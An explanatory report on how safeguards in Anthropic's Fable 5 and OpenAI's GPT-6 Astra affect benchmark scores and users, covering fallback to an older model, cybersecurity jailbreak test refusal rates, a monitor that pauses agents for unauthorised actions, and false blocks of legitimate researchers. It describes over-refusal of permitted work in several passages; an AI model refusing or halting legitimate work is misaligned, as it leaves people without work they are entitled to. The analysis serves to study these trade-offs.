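Removing the fallback to Opus 4.8 hardly changes the overall index, because few of its questions concern flagged subjects, but it changes the GPQA Diamond score by almost 38 points. Neither GPQA Diamond score measures how well Fable 5 itself answers science questions. The score with the fallback includes answers from Opus 4.8, and the score without it counts blocked questions as wrong. Both are still useful to a chemist choosing a product, because they show what she would get under each setup.

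Testers could also miss the fallback. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, so anyone who recorded only the answers could have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of the tasks in which safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, and the diverted ones may have been harder, so the safeguards don't necessarily explain the gap.

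Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 largely avoids this problem because they are the same model with different safeguards. Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, reports that the model scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with the public safeguards and 60.9% with the safeguards for trusted users. The gap is 5.1 points, or about one in 12 of the tasks the model completed with the trusted-user safeguards. The gap would change on a benchmark with more or fewer tasks that resemble hacking.

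Safeguards can prevent some tests of a model. Anthropic requires users of Fable 5 to let it keep their requests for 30 days so it can detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests under that condition.

Scores also go out of date when a classifier changes. Fable 5 got its low score on GPQA Diamond before the August change to the biology classifier, and the same model would probably score higher after it. Benchmark results for a model with such a classifier should include the test date and the share of questions blocked.

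### How OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by defenders approved under the Daybreak Blue scheme.

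Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that other customers got a more restricted version, which they could use for defensive tasks such as checking code for security flaws, but not to create exploits. OpenAI also set a stricter limit for accounts it considers higher-risk, so the model could answer a question from one user and refuse the same question from another. This can reduce false blocks if OpenAI identifies risky accounts correctly, but a security researcher whose account it misjudges will get more refusals than other users.

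Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the most dangerous abilities for approved users, but false alarms disrupt their other users to different degrees. Flagged requests to Fable 5 normally go to an older model. Astra has a separate monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by the model and can pause a task. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops for companies that connect to Astra through their own software. Stopping an agent that has been working for six hours could be far more disruptive than giving a weaker answer to one question. OpenAI warned that the system may interrupt long tasks, as well as work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

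OpenAI has a commercial reason to avoid blocking defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. But this interest in revenue could also lead the company to keep its best tools for paying organisations in its access schemes, so the interest doesn't clearly favour a lenient threshold for the public.

To support its decision, OpenAI published a comparison with its previous model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may partly reflect the choice of attacks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores.

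The system card also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. But OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers and monitoring that customers encounter, so the full product could still block more harmless requests than earlier products did. *Path to Astra* predicts "more friction than we ultimately intend" for users at launch but doesn't give a rate.

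| Part of the expected loss | Anthropic's announcements on Fable 5 | OpenAI's announcements on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harmful requests | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of outside testing; one reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases | 91.5% of requests refused in jailbreak tests |
| Chance and size of harm | No estimate | No estimate |
| False blocks | Fallback in under 5% of sessions; later, about 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A warning about friction, with no rate |
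| Cost of each false block | No estimate | No estimate |
| Running costs | No figure | "Significant compute cost" for monitoring |

The last entry comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The companies' strongest evidence is about attacks in tests, and neither set of announcements has enough information to calculate an expected loss.

The false positive rate would be the easiest gap to fill. A developer could take 1,000 flagged requests at random and ask experts which were harmless. Suppose a classifier flags 50,000 of 10 million requests, and the experts judge 900 of the 1,000 to be harmless. That implies about 45,000 false blocks, or a false positive rate of 0.45%. Repeating this separately for biologists, security staff and other groups would show which groups are wrongly blocked most often. Anthropic already keeps 30 days of Fable 5 requests, partly to find false positives, so it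 should have the data.
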